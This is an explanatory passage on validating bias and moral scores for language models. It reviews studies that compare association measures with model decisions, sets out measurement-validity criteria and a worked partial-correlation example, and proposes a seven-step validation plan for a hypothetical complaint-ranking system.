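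They then asked six small chat models how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate, on a scale of 1 to 10. The candidates differed only in gender.

| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Male | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The difference was significant for women but not for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in agentic postings. But women scored only 0.13 lower than men for agentic jobs and 0.42 higher for communal ones, so the models mostly steered women towards communal work.

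The paper calls the WEAT results "indirect" evidence because they came from embedding models, not from the chat models that gave the recommendations. Nobody measured the associations inside the chat models, so the WEAT results and the recommendations could have separate causes. The two point in the same direction, but a single agreement does not test whether WEAT scores predict recommendations.

The scores predicted behaviour less well in some of the study's other tests. Job titles had effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, but when the chat models were given only the titles, their recommendations did not differ significantly between agentic and communal jobs for either gender. The penalty for women also disappeared when the models were given the same postings but were asked to play a job seeker rating their own interest. The effect of an association seems to depend on the task and on what other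 information the model is given.

The existing data would allow a stronger test. WEAT gives each of the 40 postings an association with gender, and the chat models give each posting a gap between male and female candidates. Correlating the two would show whether the most male-sounding postings produce the largest gaps. Computing the associations from the chat models' own vectors would be better still.

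### Strong associations, small effects on decisions

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured associations and decisions in the same models, using their answers rather than embeddings. The study gave eight recent models Chilean surnames that are either common or typical of the elite. To measure association, it asked each model to divide 100 points among levels of status, such as more and less prestigious universities. To measure decisions, it had the models score 192 invented profiles of students, job applicants, researchers and people seeking legal aid, changing only the name.

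Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more points for high status than common ones, but scored profiles with elite surnames 0.01 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 also had a large association (53.6 points) but almost no difference in its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20.

With only eight models, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the study cannot rule out a strong relationship. In most models, the decisions also barely differed by surname, so there was little variation for an association to predict. The study better supports the finding that a model can have a strong association that is not reflected in its decisions, at least when the profile contains relevant evidence.

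Decisions followed associations more closely in an earlier study. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, asked eight models, all since superseded, to assign words such as *wedding* and *office* to names such as Julia and Ben. They then asked for related decisions, such as which of the two should run a workshop on weddings and which on management. The word assignments correlated with embedding-based measures of bias and predicted the decisions better than those measures did. But choosing a workshop for Julia is nearly the same task as choosing a word for her. The profiles in the Chilean study included qualifications, which may be why surnames mattered so little there.

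Bias scores should predict behaviour best when a system uses the vectors directly, without further training. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval systems that pair an embedding model with a language model. They trained 120 embedding models with different degrees of gender or political bias. The whole system's bias was linearly related to the biases of its parts, but sensitivity to the embedding model's bias varied across language models and tasks.

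As an invented example, suppose that

system bias = 0.2 + 0.5 × embedding bias

An embedding model with zero bias would leave the system with a bias of 0.2. To bring the system to zero, the embedding model would need a bias of −0.4. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of reverse bias. A developer who picked the embedding model with the score closest to zero could therefore end up with a more biased system.

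### What a score needs before anyone relies on it

Predicting behaviour is only one test of a score. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply the standards of social science to computer systems that measure constructs, their term for things nobody can observe directly. Socioeconomic status, for example, has to be inferred from data such as income and education, and each choice of data involves assumptions. The acceptability of an action is also a construct. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure.

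The table applies six of their requirements to a moral score.

| Requirement | Term | What would count against a moral score |
|---|---|---|
| A stated construct | Contestedness | It is unclear whether "wrong" means harmful, illegal or widely disapproved of |
| Coverage of the construct | Content validity | The test has many violent acts but no broken promises |
| Repeatability | Test-retest reliability | A retrained encoder puts the actions in a different order |
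| Agreement with other measures | Convergent validity | The score disagrees with an established survey of moral judgements |
| Separation from other constructs | Discriminant validity | The score follows pleasantness more closely than morality |
| Prediction | Predictive validity | The score does not match judgements or decisions that played no part in building it |

They also ask whether the results look plausible and support known hypotheses about the construct, and what happens when people use them. Validity is a matter of degree, so none of these checks is pass-or-fail.

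Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that American hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because the software was predicting the wrong thing. A moral score built from pleasant and unpleasant words could also measure the wrong thing, even if it separates *smile* from *murder* well.

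*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), on language models used as judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. A bias score can seem more reliable than it is, because a fixed encoder gives the same result each time it runs on the same sentences. A useful check therefore varies something that should not matter, such as the template or the random starting point of training. The teacher ratings that Jacobs and Wallach describe would have failed such a check. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hard to explain by a change in teaching.

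Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores may agree because both make the same mistake. Their example is crime predictions that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. FairVec's agreement with the Dos and Don'ts is similar, because both rely on pleasant and unpleasant words.

### Testing whether a moral score is only valence

If people have rated every action for both acceptability and pleasantness, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the score follows the moral ratings among actions with the same valence:

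partial r = (r_sm − r_sv × r_mv) / √((1 − r_sv²)(1 − r_mv²))

The subscripts stand for the score (s), the moral ratings (m) and valence (v), so r_sm is the correlation between the score and the moral ratings.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a score correlates at 0.80 with people's moral ratings. This is about as good as the best published results. But it also correlates at 0.85 with valence, and the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.90. If the score followed valence alone, we would expect it to correlate with the moral ratings at 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The actual figure is only 0.035 higher. Hence

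partial r = 0.035 / √(0.2775 × 0.19) = 0.035 / 0.230 = 0.15

If we instead hold the moral ratings constant, the partial correlation with valence is 0.50. Despite the 0.80, this score mainly measures pleasantness.

Even the 0.15 is uncertain, because with 100 actions its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.34. The researchers would need about 170 actions to distinguish an estimate of this size from zero. If the morality and valence ratings each had a reliability of 0.90, random error alone could explain why they correlate at 0.90 instead of 1. Morality and valence might then be the same thing for these actions, and no formula could separate them.

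Choosing better actions helps more than adding more similar ones. If the test includes enough acts like confessing and gloating to lower the correlation between the two ratings from 0.90 to 0.30, it needs only about a fifth as many actions to estimate morality's separate contribution with the same precision.

For Mistral 7B Instruct, RPAM correlated at 0.70 with human pleasantness ratings and at 0.73 with the model's own ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated with each other at 0.89. With human ratings held constant, the partial correlation between RPAM and the model's ratings is about 0.3. So RPAM seems to detect something specific to the model, but much less than one would infer from the 0.73 correlation.

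### A validation study in seven steps

Suppose a housing association wants to use a moral score to sort tenants' complaints, so that staff read about the worst conduct first. This example and its numbers are invented, but the steps would suit most uses of a moral score.

1. **Define the construct.** The researchers write down that the score should measure how wrong local adults judge the described conduct to be. This excludes how upsetting the complaint is to read and whether the conduct is illegal. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats this definition as a stage of its own, which comes before anyone designs labels or scores. The researchers also list the kinds of conduct to cover, such as threats, damage, lies and neglect.

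2. **Write the sentences and have people check them.** Crossing 40 acts with 8 agents and 6 templates gives 1,920 sentences. Some acts should be right but unpleasant, such as reporting a violent relative, and others pleasant but wrong, such as throwing a party in a neighbour's empty flat. People who do not know the purpose of the study check that each sentence is natural and that the act means the same thing whoever does it. The researchers remove the failures before they compute any scores.

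3. **Hold out templates, words and agents.** If the researchers split the 1,920 sentences at random, nearly every act will appear in both halves, and a method that has merely learned which verbs are bad will seem to work on new material. They should instead set aside whole categories, for example 10 acts, 2 agents and 2 templates. This leaves 720 sentences for developing the score and 40 in which everything is new. The other 1,160 mix old and new parts, and can show whether the score struggles more with new acts, new agents or new wording.

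4. **Collect ratings from more than one population.** The tenants and the staff may disagree about noise or unpaid rent, and older tenants may disagree with younger ones. The researchers should report the score's match with each group separately, because an average could describe a view that nobody holds. Different people should rate morality and valence, so that one answer does not influence the other. The agreement among raters also sets a limit, since no score can be expected to match ratings more closely than their own reliability allows.

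5. **Test on real text.** The researchers draw a random sample of past complaints, including the dull and ambiguous ones, and ask people to rate the conduct described. They then compare the two rankings over the whole sample and also among the serious complaints alone, where the order matters most. A sentiment program should rank the same complaints. If it does as well as the moral score, the association has no reason to use the moral score.

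6. **Test the deployed task.** The complete system receives pairs of complaints that differ only in the agent, such as a young man or an elderly woman. The researchers count how often this change moves a complaint into or out of the 50 that staff read each day. They repeat the count with several encoders, to learn whether a larger agent gap in the test sentences goes with more changes in the daily list. Without this step, they would know how the score behaves but not whether it predicts unequal treatment.

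7. **Fix in advance what would count as failure.** Before anyone scores the held-out sentences or the real complaints, the researchers publish their limits. They might decide that the score fails if its partial correlation with moral ratings is below 0.20 in either population, or if changing the agent moves more than 2% of complaints into or out of the daily list. They should also say how they will calculate the margins of error, for instance by resampling acts, agents and templates.

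The last step needs a rule for unclear results, because a gap that is not significant may still be large. Abdullah X set a limit beforehand, treating a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations between elite and common surnames as too small to matter. A model passed only if the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. Five of the eight models passed. Llama 4 Maverick's estimate was 0.095, but its 95% interval reached about 0.19, so it did not pass. GPT-5.4 Nano's estimate was close to zero, but its interval was too wide to rule out a difference above the limit.

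The same study also shows that a fixed plan can leave important checks undone. Abdullah X had planned extra checks, including repeated runs and prompts in English, on condition that spending stayed below $6.75. Spending had already reached $7.10, 35 cents over the limit, so the extra checks were not run. Keeping to the rule prevented the selection of cheaper checks for convenience, but it left the stability of the results untested. A plan for the housing association should reserve money for the checks that could overturn its conclusion.
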